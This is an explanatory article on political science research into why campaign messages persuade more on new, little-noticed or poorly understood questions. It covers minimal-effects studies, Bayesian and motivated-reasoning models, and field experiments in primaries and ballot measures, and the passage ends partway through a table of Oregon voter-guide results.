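# Why persuasion works better on new, little-noticed and poorly understood political questions

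## What makes a political question novel, low-salience or low-information

Political persuasion is the attempt to change people's views on a public question, or their votes, with a message such as an advertisement, a leaflet, a phone call or a doorstep conversation. Researchers have measured its effects since the 1940s. In elections between parties, campaign messages change very few votes. Similar messages often seem to change more minds on questions that are new, little noticed or poorly understood, though researchers disagree about how much more, and why. AI chatbots can now argue a political case with very large numbers of people, which raises the question of whether they too are more persuasive on such topics.

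An American voter in November may vote for a president and a state treasurer, and on a ballot measure, a proposed law that citizens vote on directly. She has heard about both presidential candidates for a year or more, knows their parties, and has probably voted for one of those parties before. She may never have seen the names of the candidates for treasurer, the official who looks after the state's money, but the ballot prints a party beside each. A ballot measure about, say, the staffing of dialysis clinics has no party beside it. A leaflet about the clinics may be the only information she has on the measure, while a leaflet about the presidential race has to compete with everything she has already heard.

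### The "minimal effects" finding

In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues at Columbia University repeatedly interviewed residents of Erie County, Ohio, during the presidential campaign. *The Great Divide* (Mutz, 2012) reports that only 8 percent changed their minds between May and November, and that those few had followed political media so little that the media could hardly have converted them. Lazarsfeld and Bernard Berelson, one of his co-authors, did a more elaborate study of voters in Elmira, New York, in 1948. *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication* (Klapper, 1957) reviews both studies and reports about ten cases of reinforcement, where an opinion held or hardened, for every conversion in Erie County, and about nine in Elmira. Klapper argued that people choose what to read and hear, interpret it to fit what they already think, and mostly belong to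 groups that share their views. Political scientists call this the "minimal effects" view.

In *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, Lowery and De Fleur note that critics have objected to drawing a general law from a study of one Ohio county in 1940. But the basic pattern has lasted. Mutz reports that in 2008, 70 to 80 percent of partisans knew how they would vote well before the general election campaign officially began. She also rejects the usual textbook history, in which scholars first thought the media were all-powerful, then feeble, then fairly powerful again. She argues that hardly anyone between the wars claimed to have evidence of massive effects. The later change was mostly in the kind of effect scholars looked for, such as whether news coverage alters which issues voters weigh when they judge a candidate.

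Researchers have revived this view in recent decades. Bennett and Iyengar (2008), in *A New Era of Minimal Effects?*, asked whether weak effects were returning because audiences could now choose their own channels and content. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, provided much stronger evidence by combining 40 earlier field studies with nine of their own. They concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on candidate choice in American general elections is zero. They had less evidence on television and online advertising than on mail, calls and visits, and they did not study what happens when a candidate changes position.

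An older objection comes from the political scientist John Zaller. As Mutz describes it, Zaller thinks that campaigns persuade a great many people, but that two well-funded sides cancel each other out, so opinion appears not to change. If one side stopped advertising, he thinks, the other would win by a landslide. Kalla and Broockman argue that randomised experiments largely avoid this problem. When researchers pick at random which individuals receive a leaflet, the opposing campaign does not know who they are and cannot aim its reply at them alone, so any effect of the leaflet should still show up. Kalla and Broockman concede, however, that most such experiments measure one extra contact rather than a whole campaign, so many tiny effects could still add up.

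Researchers noticed the exception for unfamiliar questions almost as early as the rule itself. Klapper wrote that the media are "quite effective" at forming opinions on new issues, especially those unconnected to people's existing attitudes. On such issues, he reasoned, people have no leaning to defend, their group has no settled norm, and the friends whose lead they usually follow have not made up their minds. He took the claim from a 1948 article by Berelson and gave no figure for it.

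There are at least four possible explanations for the exception: newness, lack of attention, lack of knowledge and lack of a party label. Klapper also cited experiments by Kelley and Volkart, who found that people more readily accepted a message against their group's norms when the issue mattered little to the group. He called the findings highly indicative but not clear-cut. Mutz points to races for low-level offices, where recognising a name can be enough to win a vote. Kalla and Broockman attribute the exception to voters having no party to go by.

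### Four properties that often occur together

A *novel* question has only recently entered public debate, so few people have heard the arguments or learned where the parties stand. Suppose a president proposes on Monday to send every household $500. By Tuesday the whole country is talking about the proposal, which is easy to understand, and everyone knows the president's party. But hardly anyone has heard the argument that the payments would push up prices, or the reply to it.

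A *low-salience* question is one people seldom think or hear about, whether or not it is new. The minimum wage is an example in a year when nobody is campaigning on it, even though the question is decades old, the idea is simple, and most people who follow politics know which party wants it higher.

On a *low-information* question, people know few relevant facts, even if the subject comes up often. American politicians have fought over foreign aid for generations, often along party lines, but few voters could say even roughly how much the government spends on it.

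The remaining property is the absence of a *party cue*, a signal of which party supports a candidate or position. A presidential primary between two famous politicians lacks one. Voters may know both candidates well and hear about them daily, but they cannot use party labels to choose between them because both belong to the same party.

Most real cases are less pure. The entries below are rough judgements about typical cases.

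| Question | Novel? | Low-salience? | Low-information? | No party cue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President, general election | No | No | No | No |
| State treasurer, with party labels | The candidates often are | Yes | Yes | No |
| State court seat, without party labels | The candidates often are | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unfamiliar ballot measure | Yes | Usually | Yes | Usually |
| Policy on a much-discussed new technology | Yes | No | Yes | Often, at first |

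The distinctions matter because each possible cause of the larger effects predicts something different. If the missing party label explains them, printing labels on the ballot should shrink them at once, however little voters know. If missing facts explain them, a neutral fact sheet should also shrink them. If newness explains them, they should fade over months as the arguments spread, even among people who never learn the details.

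Low salience can make persuasion easier or harder. People may easily change an opinion they have barely thought about, for reasons that a simple model in the next section makes exact. But someone who does not care about dialysis clinics is also likely to throw away a leaflet about them unread. A message can persuade people only after they notice and understand it, which is called reception.

Studies seldom vary one of these properties while holding the others constant. A primary removes the party cue, but it usually also has lesser-known candidates and thinner news coverage. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers working with Kalla and Broockman left leaflets at the same doors about the race for governor, which had party labels, and a race for the state Supreme Court, which did not. Converted to percentage points, the leaflets raised support by about 9 points in the court race and by between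 3 and 4 points in the governor's race. This is consistent with Kalla and Broockman's argument about party cues, as they say, but voters had presumably also heard and thought less about the court race, and the leaflets made different arguments. The comparison is also noisy, because the gap of 5 or 6 points is hardly larger than its standard error, the usual measure of how far chance alone moves an estimate.

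### How researchers measure a persuasion effect

A persuasion effect is the average change in opinion or vote choice that a message causes, measured against people who did not get it. The simplest unit is the *percentage point*. If 52 percent of people who got the message back a candidate, compared with 50 percent of those who did not, the effect is 2 points. Some researchers instead score a vote for the candidate as 1 and a vote for the opponent as −1, which doubles the apparent effect of every voter who switches. Kalla and Broockman had to rescore such studies before combining them with the rest.

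Other researchers report effects in *standard deviations*, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. For a yes-or-no choice with a share *p* saying yes, the standard deviation is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*). In a race split 50–50 that is 0.5, so a shift of 1 point (0.01) is 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.12 standard deviations is about 6 points. This conversion holds only near an even split. Where 90 percent already agree, the standard deviation is 0.3, so an effect of 0.02 standard deviations is 0.6 points.

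Many survey experiments ask respondents to mark how far they agree with a statement on a *0 to 100 scale*. A 3-point effect on such a scale could mean that everyone moved by 3 points and nobody crossed the middle, so it does not mean that 3 people in 100 changed sides.

The spread of answers also affects comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar questions. Suppose answers on an obscure question cluster around the middle, with a standard deviation of 20 scale points, while answers on a polarised one have a standard deviation of 35. A 3-point shift is then 0.15 standard deviations on the obscure question and about 0.09 on the polarised one. Someone who measured the shifts only in standard deviations would conclude that opinion on the obscure question was easier to move, although the average respondent moved equally far on both.

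Another distinction can change a result several times over. Campaigns never reach everyone they try to reach, so an experiment can report either the effect of *being assigned* to contact or the effect of *being reached*. Suppose a campaign picks 1,000 voters at random for a visit and leaves another 1,000 alone. Canvassers find 200 of the first group at home, which is 20 percent. Afterwards 500 of the voters left alone support the candidate, against 520 of those assigned to a visit. The effect of assignment is 20 extra supporters in 1,000, or 2 points. But a visit that never took place cannot have changed anyone's mind, so all 20 must come from the 200 people who opened the door:

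2 points ÷ 0.20 = 10 points among those reached.

Both figures are correct. The 2 points are the average effect on everyone the campaign tried to reach (the intent-to-treat effect), and the 10 points are the average effect on those who had a conversation (the complier average causal effect). Comparing the 200 directly with the 1,000 who were left alone would be a mistake, because people who are at home and answer the door may differ from people who don't.

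The division also magnifies the uncertainty. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95 percent margin of error on the 2-point estimate is about 4.4 points either way, which becomes 22 points on the 10-point estimate. Smaller samples widen the margin further. A canvassing experiment by Potter and Gray, one of those Kalla and Broockman combined, has an estimate of 24 points with a range from −64 to 112, and the top of that range is impossible.

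In their own experiments, Kalla and Broockman avoided most of this problem by having canvassers visit both groups. Canvassers followed the same script until they had identified the voter, then delivered either the campaign's message or a placebo. This let the researchers compare the two groups using only people who had opened the door. For the earlier studies, they used the effect among people reached wherever they could get it, so unanswered doors are not a good explanation for their estimate of zero effect.

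The last distinction is between two kinds of randomised test. In a *field experiment*, real campaigns contact voters, who may ignore the message, hear the other side, or forget the message before researchers ask for their opinion. In a *survey experiment*, respondents see the message in a questionnaire and usually answer immediately. Nearly all of them receive it and no opponent replies, so the effects are likely to be larger whatever the subject.

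Kalla and Broockman add that field experiments mostly measure opinion close to election day and are mostly about candidates, while survey experiments tend to take place far from any election and are mostly about issues. A study of an unfamiliar policy is therefore likely to be a survey experiment that measures opinion immediately, and a study of a general election is likely to be a field experiment that measures it weeks later. Some of the gap between their results may come from the method rather than the question.

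## Why weakly held opinions move further, in a simple model

Even if researchers tested every question by the same method, we would still have reason to expect larger effects on unfamiliar ones, where a message has less to compete with. Bayes' rule, the probability formula for revising a belief given new evidence, quantifies this. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions about Perceptual Bias*, applied the rule to a voter judging a politician's honesty. The same arithmetic works for an opinion about a policy, with some reservations.

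### How far one message should move an opinion

The voter starts with a best guess and some uncertainty around it. A message then points to a different value, and she moves part of the way towards it:

new opinion = old opinion + *w* × (message − old opinion)

*w* = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + message variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Prior variance measures how unsure she is of her prior opinion, the one she held before the message arrived. Message variance measures how unreliable she thinks the message is, so it is high for a rumour and low for the findings of a thorough investigation. The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 0 for someone who is already certain and close to 1 for someone with almost no idea.

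Suppose Ruth and Sam both rate a proposal at 40 on a scale from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favour). Ruth has followed the debate for years, and her opinion has a standard deviation of 5. Sam heard of the proposal last week, and his opinion has a standard deviation of 20. Both read an article whose evidence points to a rating of 70, and they give the article a standard deviation of 20.

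- For Ruth, *w* = 25 ÷ (25 + 400) = 0.059, so she moves 0.059 × 30 = 1.8 points, to about 42.
- For Sam, *w* = 400 ÷ (400 + 400) = 0.5, so he moves 0.5 × 30 = 15 points, to 55.

The numbers are invented, but the more than eightfold gap comes entirely from how sure Sam and Ruth were beforehand. In this model, Sam's prior opinion carries as much weight as one such article, and Ruth's carries as much as sixteen (400 ÷ 25). The new article therefore makes up half of Sam's evidence and a seventeenth of Ruth's.

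Sam is harder to move after the first article. A second article, equally credible and also pointing to 70, moves him only 5 more points, because he is now surer of his opinion and already closer to 70. It moves Ruth another 1.6 points, nearly as far as the first did, so Sam's shift is now about three times hers, down from more than eight times. An experimenter who reached Sam after he had read the first article would record an effect of 5 points and might conclude that he was never very persuadable. Researchers call this kind of earlier exposure pretreatment.

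Now suppose the second article points to 10 instead, as far below 40 as the first was above it. Sam drops from 55 to 40, and Ruth also returns to 40. This illustrates Zaller's point about rival campaigns. Each article moved Sam by 15 points, but a pollster who interviewed him before the first and after the second would find no change. A balanced debate can still make opinion harder to move. Sam is surer of his 40 than he was, because he now has three articles' worth of evidence behind it, so another article pointing to 70 would move him by 7.5 points, half as far as the first one did.

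Ruth and Sam hold the same position with different strength, and survey researchers find that position and strength can vary separately in practice. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, asked students where they stood on affirmative action and gun control, and separately how strongly they felt. The correlation between the strength of an opinion and its extremity never exceeded 0.20. Some students took extreme positions they did not much care about, and others felt strongly about moderate ones. Other researchers define strength by how readily an opinion comes to mind. *Driven to Extremes* (2019) places attitudes on a continuum from nonexistent to strong, according to how closely a person's memory links the subject to a judgement of it. Certainty, strength of feeling and ease of recall are different, and only certainty corresponds directly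 to the variance in the formula.

The formula also fits facts better than values. Gerber and Green distinguish beliefs about the world from preferences, meaning what a voter likes and dislikes. Two voters might agree on what a staffing rule for dialysis clinics would cost and still disagree about whether it was worth the money. Bullock (2007), in *Bayesian Updating of Political Beliefs*, replies that an attitude can be treated as a belief that something is good or bad, so the same mathematics could cover both. That works if the article changes what Sam expects the proposal to do. If he objects on principle, he could accept every fact in the article and stay at 40.

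Bullock also points out that in this version of the model, every message makes people more certain, however much it surprises them. He shows that this flaw disappears if people are also unsure how widely the evidence ought to vary. A big enough surprise can then leave them less certain than before, so a shock such as a financial crash could reopen a question that most people had settled.

People also update less than Bayes' rule requires. Hill's *Learning Together Slowly* found in an experiment on political facts that they moved about 73 percent as far as they should, with a modest bias towards what they already believed. If this applied equally to Ruth and Sam, Ruth would move by about 1.3 points and Sam by about 11, still more than eight times as far.

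### Messages that people never notice

So far both of them have read the article. Outside an experiment, Sam probably wouldn't have. The best-known attempt to deal with this is the "Receive-Accept-Sample" model in Zaller's book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A person must first receive a message. *Testing the RAS Model*, a study of the 1988 Canadian election, explains that people who follow politics closely are much more likely to do so. She then accepts or rejects the message. If she accepts it, it joins the other considerations in her memory, which are her reasons for leaning one way or the other. When a pollster asks for her opinion, she gives a rough average of whichever considerations come to mind.

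*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) describes two ways people resist a message, partisan and inertial. *Partisan resistance* means rejecting a message because it conflicts with one's party or general outlook. According to a summary of Zaller's book from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, people resist an argument that conflicts with their views only if they know enough to see the conflict. A Republican who has never heard of a proposal may therefore accept an argument for it that she would reject if she knew the proposal came from the Democrats.

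*Inertial resistance* comes from the number of considerations a person already has. It works much like the prior in Bayes' rule. Ruth already has sixteen reasons, so a seventeenth moves her opinion less. An unfamiliar question weakens both kinds of resistance, because people have few stored reasons and often cannot tell which side their party is on. Sides and colleagues therefore predicted that television advertising would matter more in down-ballot races than in presidential ones, and their results fit the prediction.

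The same obscurity keeps the message from arriving in the first place. Suppose Ruth is typical of voters on a salient question and Sam of voters on an obscure one, and that 90 percent of voters notice a message about the first but only 20 percent notice a message about the second. The average effect on everyone the campaign tried to reach is then:

- salient question: 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.6 points
- obscure question: 0.2 × 15 = 3.0 points

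The effect is still larger on the obscure question, but less than twice as large. If fewer than about 11 percent of voters noticed the message about that question, the effect would be larger on the salient one.

Researchers who showed every respondent the article in a survey experiment would find effects of 1.8 points on the familiar question and 15 on the obscure one. Researchers who posted it through letterboxes in a field experiment would find 1.6 and 3.0. Survey experiments would therefore overstate the size of persuasion effects. They would also exaggerate how much more persuadable people are on obscure questions, because they remove the main obstacle that obscurity creates.

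Reception and resistance also vary between voters in the same campaign. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1962 that voters with a moderate grasp of politics are sometimes the easiest to persuade. *Bringing Converse Back In*, an article by Zaller, explains that such voters pay enough attention to hear the campaign but know too little to resist it. The table below shows how this can happen. The first and last rows use Sam's and Ruth's levels of certainty, and the middle row uses a level in between. All three voters start at 40, and the message again points to 70.

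| Attention to politics | Chance of noticing the message | Standard deviation of prior opinion | Shift if noticed | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 20 | 15 points | 1.5 points |
| Middling | 50% | 10 | 6 points | 3.0 points |
| High | 90% | 5 | 1.8 points | 1.6 points |

Which group moves furthest depends on how widely the message is noticed. If 90 percent of every group notices it, the average shifts become 13.5, 5.4 and 1.6 points, and the least attentive voters move furthest. If only 1, 10 and 60 percent notice it, the shifts are about 0.2, 0.6 and 1.1 points, and the most attentive voters move furthest. This flexibility is also a weakness of the theory, because researchers can make almost any pattern of results fit unless they separately measure who noticed the message.

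In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller maintains that his book's core model is sound but says he paid too little attention to opinions that political leaders cannot easily shape, such as racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes. Some of these opinions may not show up in polls until something provokes them. In 1963, for example, President Kennedy believed that voters would throw him out if South Vietnam fell to the communists, although polls at the time did not show so deep a commitment.

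If Zaller is right, voters may resist persuasion even on a new question. Nobody has heard the arguments about a tax proposed this morning, but many voters already have firm views about taxes, which may lead them to reject a message in favour of the new tax immediately.

### Opinions that may not exist

Sam had an opinion to revise, but Converse doubted that most people have one on many of the questions pollsters ask. In a 1964 essay, he examined interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

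People's answers in 1956 predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If they had been gradually changing their minds, their 1958 answers should have been the better predictor. Converse concluded that a small group held fixed opinions and everyone else answered more or less as if tossing a coin. He called the coin-toss answers "non-attitudes". This explanation fitted the answers almost perfectly on a question about whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, on which he estimated that less than 20 percent of the electorate had real opinions. It fitted less well on the other questions, where he thought a small third group was genuinely changing its mind.

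*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* used the same interviews to reject the claim that only 20 to 30 percent of Americans had true attitudes. It argues partly that people can have an attitude even if their answers vary from one interview to the next. In the model, for example, Sam's best guess is 40, but with a standard deviation of 20 he finds a wide range of ratings plausible. If he answered each time by picking a rating at random from that range, he would pick one above 50 about three times in ten. A pollster who asked only "for or against?" would see him switch sides repeatedly, although he leans against the proposal throughout.

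Respondents who answer at random make a persuasion effect harder to detect, but they should not create one, because people who got the message and people who did not should answer at random in the same way. A more serious problem is that a respondent with no opinion may read an argument, hear the question a minute later, and repeat the argument because nothing else comes to mind. Zaller's account of how people answer surveys makes this quite likely. According to lecture slides on his book from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020), people average the considerations that are "immediately salient or accessible to them". If the message is the only consideration a respondent has, it determines her answer. The experimenter would then record a large and real difference between the two groups, even though it might not reflect any opinion that the respondent would recognise as hers the following week.

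Researchers can check by interviewing people again later, or by looking at whether they act on their new answers. Zaller reports a discouraging result on whether people act, from Gabriel Lenz's book *Follow the Leader?* (2012). Lenz found that party supporters readily adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when they vote. On a ballot measure, however, the answer is the vote, so if a citizen makes up her mind about dialysis clinics solely from a leaflet she reads on the way to the polling station, her vote counts as much as a lifelong expert's.

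### When people argue back

In the Bayesian account, Ruth takes the article at face value and changes her opinion only a little because she already knows so much. Lodge and Taber think that people like her often look for what is wrong with the article instead of weighing it against what they know. In their theory of *motivated reasoning*, anyone who has thought about a political figure or issue stores a positive or negative feeling, called an affective tag, along with it. The feeling comes to mind before the facts do and influences how the person treats whatever comes next.

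Taber and Lodge tested this in two experiments with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University in New York. The students could open eight of sixteen hidden arguments about affirmative action or gun control, each labelled with the group that had made it. They then switched to the other issue and rated four arguments for it and four against. The researchers repeatedly told them to be fair and told them they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

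The students who knew most about politics chose arguments from their own side 70 to 75 percent of the time. Those with the most knowledge or the strongest feelings also spent 25 to 50 percent longer on arguments they disagreed with. When Taber and Lodge asked the students to write down their thoughts in the second experiment, they mostly criticised the opposing arguments.

After students rated the balanced set of arguments on affirmative action, the third with the strongest feelings held positions about 30 percent more extreme than before, while the third with the weakest feelings did not change detectably. A Bayesian who gave both sides equal credit would have stayed roughly where she was or moved towards the middle, so the shift among students with the strongest feelings is hard to explain with the simple model.

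This evidence is limited, though. The participants were small groups of students at one university, and the researchers measured how strongly they felt rather than assigning it, so students who cared more may have differed in other ways. Taber and Lodge note that most earlier attempts to find such polarisation by measuring opinions directly before and after had failed. Both issues were also old and familiar, and a balanced set of arguments shows how people defend an opinion rather than how far a one-sided message would move them.

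Bayes' rule and biased reading are not strictly incompatible either. Taber and Lodge write that Bayesian updating requires people to keep new evidence separate from their prior opinions. Bullock says it does not, because the rule governs how people combine evidence with their prior opinions and leaves open how they interpret that evidence. If Ruth picks the article apart and ends up treating it as evidence for a rating of 20, the formula moves her down 1.2 points. Bartels (2002), in *Beyond the Running Tally*, measured partisan bias inside a Bayesian model and found it pervasive. Gerber and Green reviewed a wider range of evidence and thought that biased perception had less support than scholars often suppose.

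They also proposed a way to tell the accounts apart. Democrats and Republicans who are equally unsure beforehand and trust the source equally should move equally far if they update as Bayesians, but not if their perception is biased. Experiments in which opposing groups update by similar amounts therefore count against strong versions of motivated reasoning. The conditions matter because a Republican who moves less after reading a Democratic leaflet may just trust it less.

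On an old question, a hostile message moves Ruth slightly towards its position in the Bayesian model, while under motivated reasoning it leaves her where she was, perhaps even more convinced. On a new question, both accounts imply that the first message should have an unusually large effect, since Sam has little evidence or feeling to set against it. In the Bayesian model, the order of messages makes no difference. Sam ends at 40 whether he first reads the article pointing to 70 or the one pointing to 10, so a side that starts late can catch up with an equal number of equally good messages. But under motivated reasoning, the first article gives Sam a feeling about the proposal that makes him read the second more sceptically.

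Some evidence supports this advantage of going first. Gerber and Green describe a 1993 experiment in which Koehler gave people preconceptions about scientific issues he had made up, so nobody could already have an opinion on them. When asked to rate research on those issues, people judged studies that agreed with their new preconceptions to be sounder. Resisting a message may entrench an opinion further. In *Meta Cognition and Resistance to Political Persuasion*, a panel experiment during the 2012 presidential campaign, voters less engaged in politics were less likely to argue against an attack on their preferred candidate. Those who did resist grew more certain of their views over the following weeks.

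Motivated reasoning also implies that people can have feelings about some political questions the first time they hear them. Taber and Lodge use Hillary Clinton as an example of a politician whose name triggers liking or dislike before people have consciously registered who she is. When such a politician announces a policy nobody has heard of, voters have no stored arguments about it, but many will know at once how they feel. The policy should then be about as hard to argue for or against as one they have debated for years.

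## Primaries and ballot measures, where no party label guides the vote

Voters can decide what they think of a candidate they have never heard of from the party label alone, just as they can decide what they think of a politician's new policy from their feelings about her. Kalla and Broockman think this is a large part of why campaign contact achieves so little in general elections. If they are right, contact should achieve more in primaries and on ballot measures.

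### How a party label could block persuasion

Campaign contact might change a vote by giving the voter a new reason, or by reminding her of one she already has so that it is on her mind when she decides. Kalla and Broockman argue that both are difficult close to a general election.

By then, news coverage has already reported most of what a campaign could tell voters. Voters have not learned all of it, but they probably won't learn from one more leaflet what they didn't learn from weeks of coverage. The facts they do learn rarely draw them away from their party, because Americans' opinions on policy and race now align with their party more closely than they used to. A Democrat who favours abortion rights may learn from a canvasser that the Democratic candidate favours them too, but she was going to vote for that candidate anyway.

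Reminders work best on people who would otherwise have overlooked the point. Late in a campaign, both sides have already reminded voters of everything they think will help, and many voters care more about the candidate's party than about any of those points.

In a Democratic primary, learning that only one candidate has a record of defending abortion rights could decide a voter's choice. Kalla and Broockman therefore predict that campaign contact will persuade voters in primaries and on ballot measures even in the last weeks before the vote. In a general election, they expect it to persuade voters only well ahead of the vote, and they expect the effect to fade before election day.

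They also argue that rival campaigns fight over many primaries and ballot measures as hard as they do over general elections. If contact still works in those contests, competing arguments cannot be enough to cancel its effect, so party labels must help cancel it in general elections.

### The pooled results

For general elections, Kalla and Broockman averaged the effects of contact within two months of the vote. Visits and phone calls raised support by 0.58 points on average, with a 95 percent interval from −0.50 to 1.66. Mail, advertising and other impersonal contact raised it by 0.28 points, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.83. Both intervals include zero and exclude effects of 2 points or more.

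On ballot measures the average effect was 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. In primaries it was 4.5 points. Kalla and Broockman describe both results as clear and significant, but in their accepted manuscript the interval for primaries runs from −1.4 to 10.4, so it includes zero. That average rests on seven estimates from five experiments:

| Primary | Type of contact | Effect (points) | 95% interval |
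|---|---|---|---|
| County commissioner | Visits by the candidate | 42.3 | 5.1 to 79.5 |
| County commissioner | Phone calls | 18.6 | 2.9 to 34.3 |
| County commissioner | Visits by volunteers | 18.3 | −7.2 to 43.8 |
| Congress, 1974 | Mail | 8.8 | −6.5 to 24.1 |
| Governor of Pennsylvania, 2002 | Mail and phone calls | 2.3 | −5.2 to 9.8 |
| Congress | Mail | 1.4 | 0.6 to 2.2 |
| State supreme court | Recorded phone calls | 0.4 | −0.8 to 1.6 |

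The three largest estimates all come from one experiment by the political scientist Kevin Arceneaux, in a race for county commissioner. Taken literally, the first means that the candidate won over more than four in ten of the people she met. But its standard error is 19 points, so the experiment is good evidence that her visits helped but gives only a very rough idea of how much. It is also unclear whether the missing party label mattered, since voters may just like meeting the candidate. Kalla and Broockman also cite an experiment in a general election for a county commission, with party labels, in which visits by the candidate raised support by 21 points (interval 0.3 to 41).

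The two most precise experiments found much smaller effects. The results for the recorded calls are hard to reconcile with the idea that obscure contests are easy to influence. Few voters know much about candidates for a state supreme court, and because this was a primary, party labels could not help them choose. Yet the calls gained the candidate fewer than two net votes in a typical precinct, where about 211 people voted. But a recorded call the day before an election is a weak message, and many people hang up.

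The 4.5-point average is much higher than these two results because Kalla and Broockman assumed that the true effect varies from one contest to another, which gives small, noisy experiments more influence. Weighting the seven estimates by their precision alone gives an average of about 1.2 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 1.8. This average is clearly above zero, but nearly all the weight falls on the recorded calls and the congressional mail. A reasonable reading is that ordinary contact in primaries probably has some effect, but nobody has a good estimate of its size.

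The argument about competition is also weaker for primaries than Kalla and Broockman suggest. They write that nearly all the primaries and ballot measures were competitive, but in their online appendix they classify two of the five primaries as uncompetitive, including the congressional primary with the most precise result. Most of the evidence that persuasion still works amid fierce competition therefore comes from ballot measures.

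The appendix also lists four experiments with campaign signs that are not included in these averages. In two primaries that attracted little attention, for a mayor and a county commissioner, the signs appeared to reduce the candidate's support by 1.4 points each time, with standard errors of 5.7 and 3.1. In general elections for Congress and for governor, they increased it by 2.6 and 1.8 points, with standard errors of 1.8 and 0.9. The theory predicts the opposite pattern, but the estimates for the primaries are too noisy to rule out a gain of several points.

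### The closest comparisons

A few experiments come closer than these averages to isolating the effect of the label.

The political scientist Alan Gerber randomly chose city wards to receive mail for members of Congress seeking re-election. The mail raised the member's vote share by 1.4 points in a primary, with a standard error of 0.4, and by 0.1 points in a general election, with a standard error of 0.25. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 1.3 points, whose standard error is about 0.5. Heavy advertising by the other side is not a good explanation either, because the general-election opponent was weak and did not actively campaign. This makes the experiment the best single piece of evidence that party labels weaken persuasion, although the two electorates also differed, since many people who vote in November skip the primary.

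Kalla and Broockman's own experiments all used one canvassing organisation, Working America. In April 2015 its canvassers visited voters about six weeks before Philadelphia's Democratic primary for mayor, a competitive race with no incumbent. A week later, voters who had heard the campaign's message were about 11 points more likely to support its candidate than voters who had heard the placebo. In the last week of the campaign the estimate was still 9 points, but it was so imprecise that chance could easily have produced it. In the 2016 general election, the organisation's field experiments in Ohio, North Carolina, Florida and Missouri showed an average effect of −0.005 standard deviations, or about a quarter of a point in the wrong direction, on opinions measured within two months of the vote. Bad canvassing probably doesn't explain the 2016 result, since the same organisation had persuaded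 voters in Philadelphia.

But a mayoral primary in one city differs from a presidential election year in many ways besides the party label. A closer comparison for the Philadelphia primary is a special election for a seat in Washington state's legislature, also in 2015. Working America's canvassers visited voters there about as long before the vote, but the race was between parties. They gained 6 points immediately and 2 points in a survey after the election. Both figures are lower than Philadelphia's, as the theory predicts. But the immediate gap of 5 points is no larger than its standard error, and the later gap of 7 points is slightly smaller than its standard error, so both could easily have arisen by chance even if the label made no difference.

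The North Carolina leaflets described earlier raised support by 0.18 standard deviations in the state Supreme Court race, which had no party labels on the ballot, and by 0.07 in the race for governor, which did. On the same visits, canvassers tried to persuade voters in person about the presidential and Senate races, with effects of −0.03 and 0.04 standard deviations. A leaflet about an obscure judge apparently did more than a conversation about a presidential candidate. Later in the campaign, Kalla and Broockman compared changes over time among voters the canvassers had and had not reached. This weaker method gave similar estimates for the leaflets, 0.14 for the court and 0.07 for the governor.

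The leaflet about the governor may have had more influence than its average effect suggests. It attacked the Republican incumbent for the money the state had lost through his support for a law on which bathrooms transgender people could use. It appeared to make Black voters more likely to support his Democratic opponent and white voters less likely to. If so, many people responded to the leaflet even though the candidates had party labels, and their responses partly cancelled out. The court result is also uncertain, because voters often answered the survey at home, perhaps with the leaflet in front of them, and might not have remembered it in the polling booth.

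### Five experiments on ballot measures

The average for ballot measures is more reliable than the one for primaries, although its 23 estimates come from only five experiments. Kalla and Broockman describe all five in their appendix.

The earliest study, in 2003, was about a sales tax to pay for public transport in one city. Canvassers reached 63 percent of the voters they tried to contact and raised support among them by an estimated 2.3 points, with a standard error of also 2.3 points. The measure faced little opposition and passed with 73 percent of the vote.

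In Los Angeles in 2004, canvassers talked to voters about two fiercely contested state measures, using a positive message with some voters and a negative one with others. The two messages had estimated effects of 13 and 24 points on a measure to relax California's "three strikes" law, which sets long sentences for repeat offenders. The estimates were close to 0 and 5 points on a measure to make large companies pay most of the cost of their employees' health insurance. The standard errors were between 10 and 14 points, so the experiment provides very little evidence either way.

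The third experiment took place in Colorado in 2008. Over two months, campaigners made up to four visits and two phone calls to urge a "no" vote on five amendments. Kalla and Broockman estimate that, among voters who were reached, the effects were 6.3 points on whether a fetus is legally a person, 4.2 on affirmative action, 4.0 on payroll deductions, 3.2 on campaign donations and 3.0 on union membership as a condition of employment.

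These figures may be too high. To calculate them, Kalla and Broockman took the "no" share on the affirmative action amendment to be 9.4 percent in precincts without canvassing. Statewide, the amendment came within 2 points of a tie, so almost half of voters must have opposed it. The counts they used may be the lead of "no" over "yes" rather than the number of "no" votes. If so, the effects should be half as large, about 1.5 to 3 points, but in the same direction.

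The fourth, in 2011, was about collective bargaining, the right of workers to negotiate through a union. Canvassing raised support for the campaign's side by 6.5 points, with a standard error of 2.1, in a survey taken around the day before the vote. The result is striking because the question was not obscure. The two sides fought hard over it, and the parties have disagreed about unions for generations.

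The last experiment is the most informative. In 2008, an advocacy group mailed Oregon voters a guide giving the group's position on each of twelve statewide measures. Todd Rogers and Joel Middleton randomly assigned precincts to get the guide or not and compared the official results, so they did not have to rely on what voters told an interviewer. The table shows how far the guide moved votes towards the positions it recommended. The standard errors are between 0.5 and 0.9 points.

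| Subject of the measure | Statewide winning margin (points) | Effect of the guide (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Political use of money collected with public resources | 1 | 2.8 |
| Minimum prison sentences for theft, drugs and burglary | 2 | 2.7 |
| Limits on teaching in languages other than English | 12 | 2.7 |
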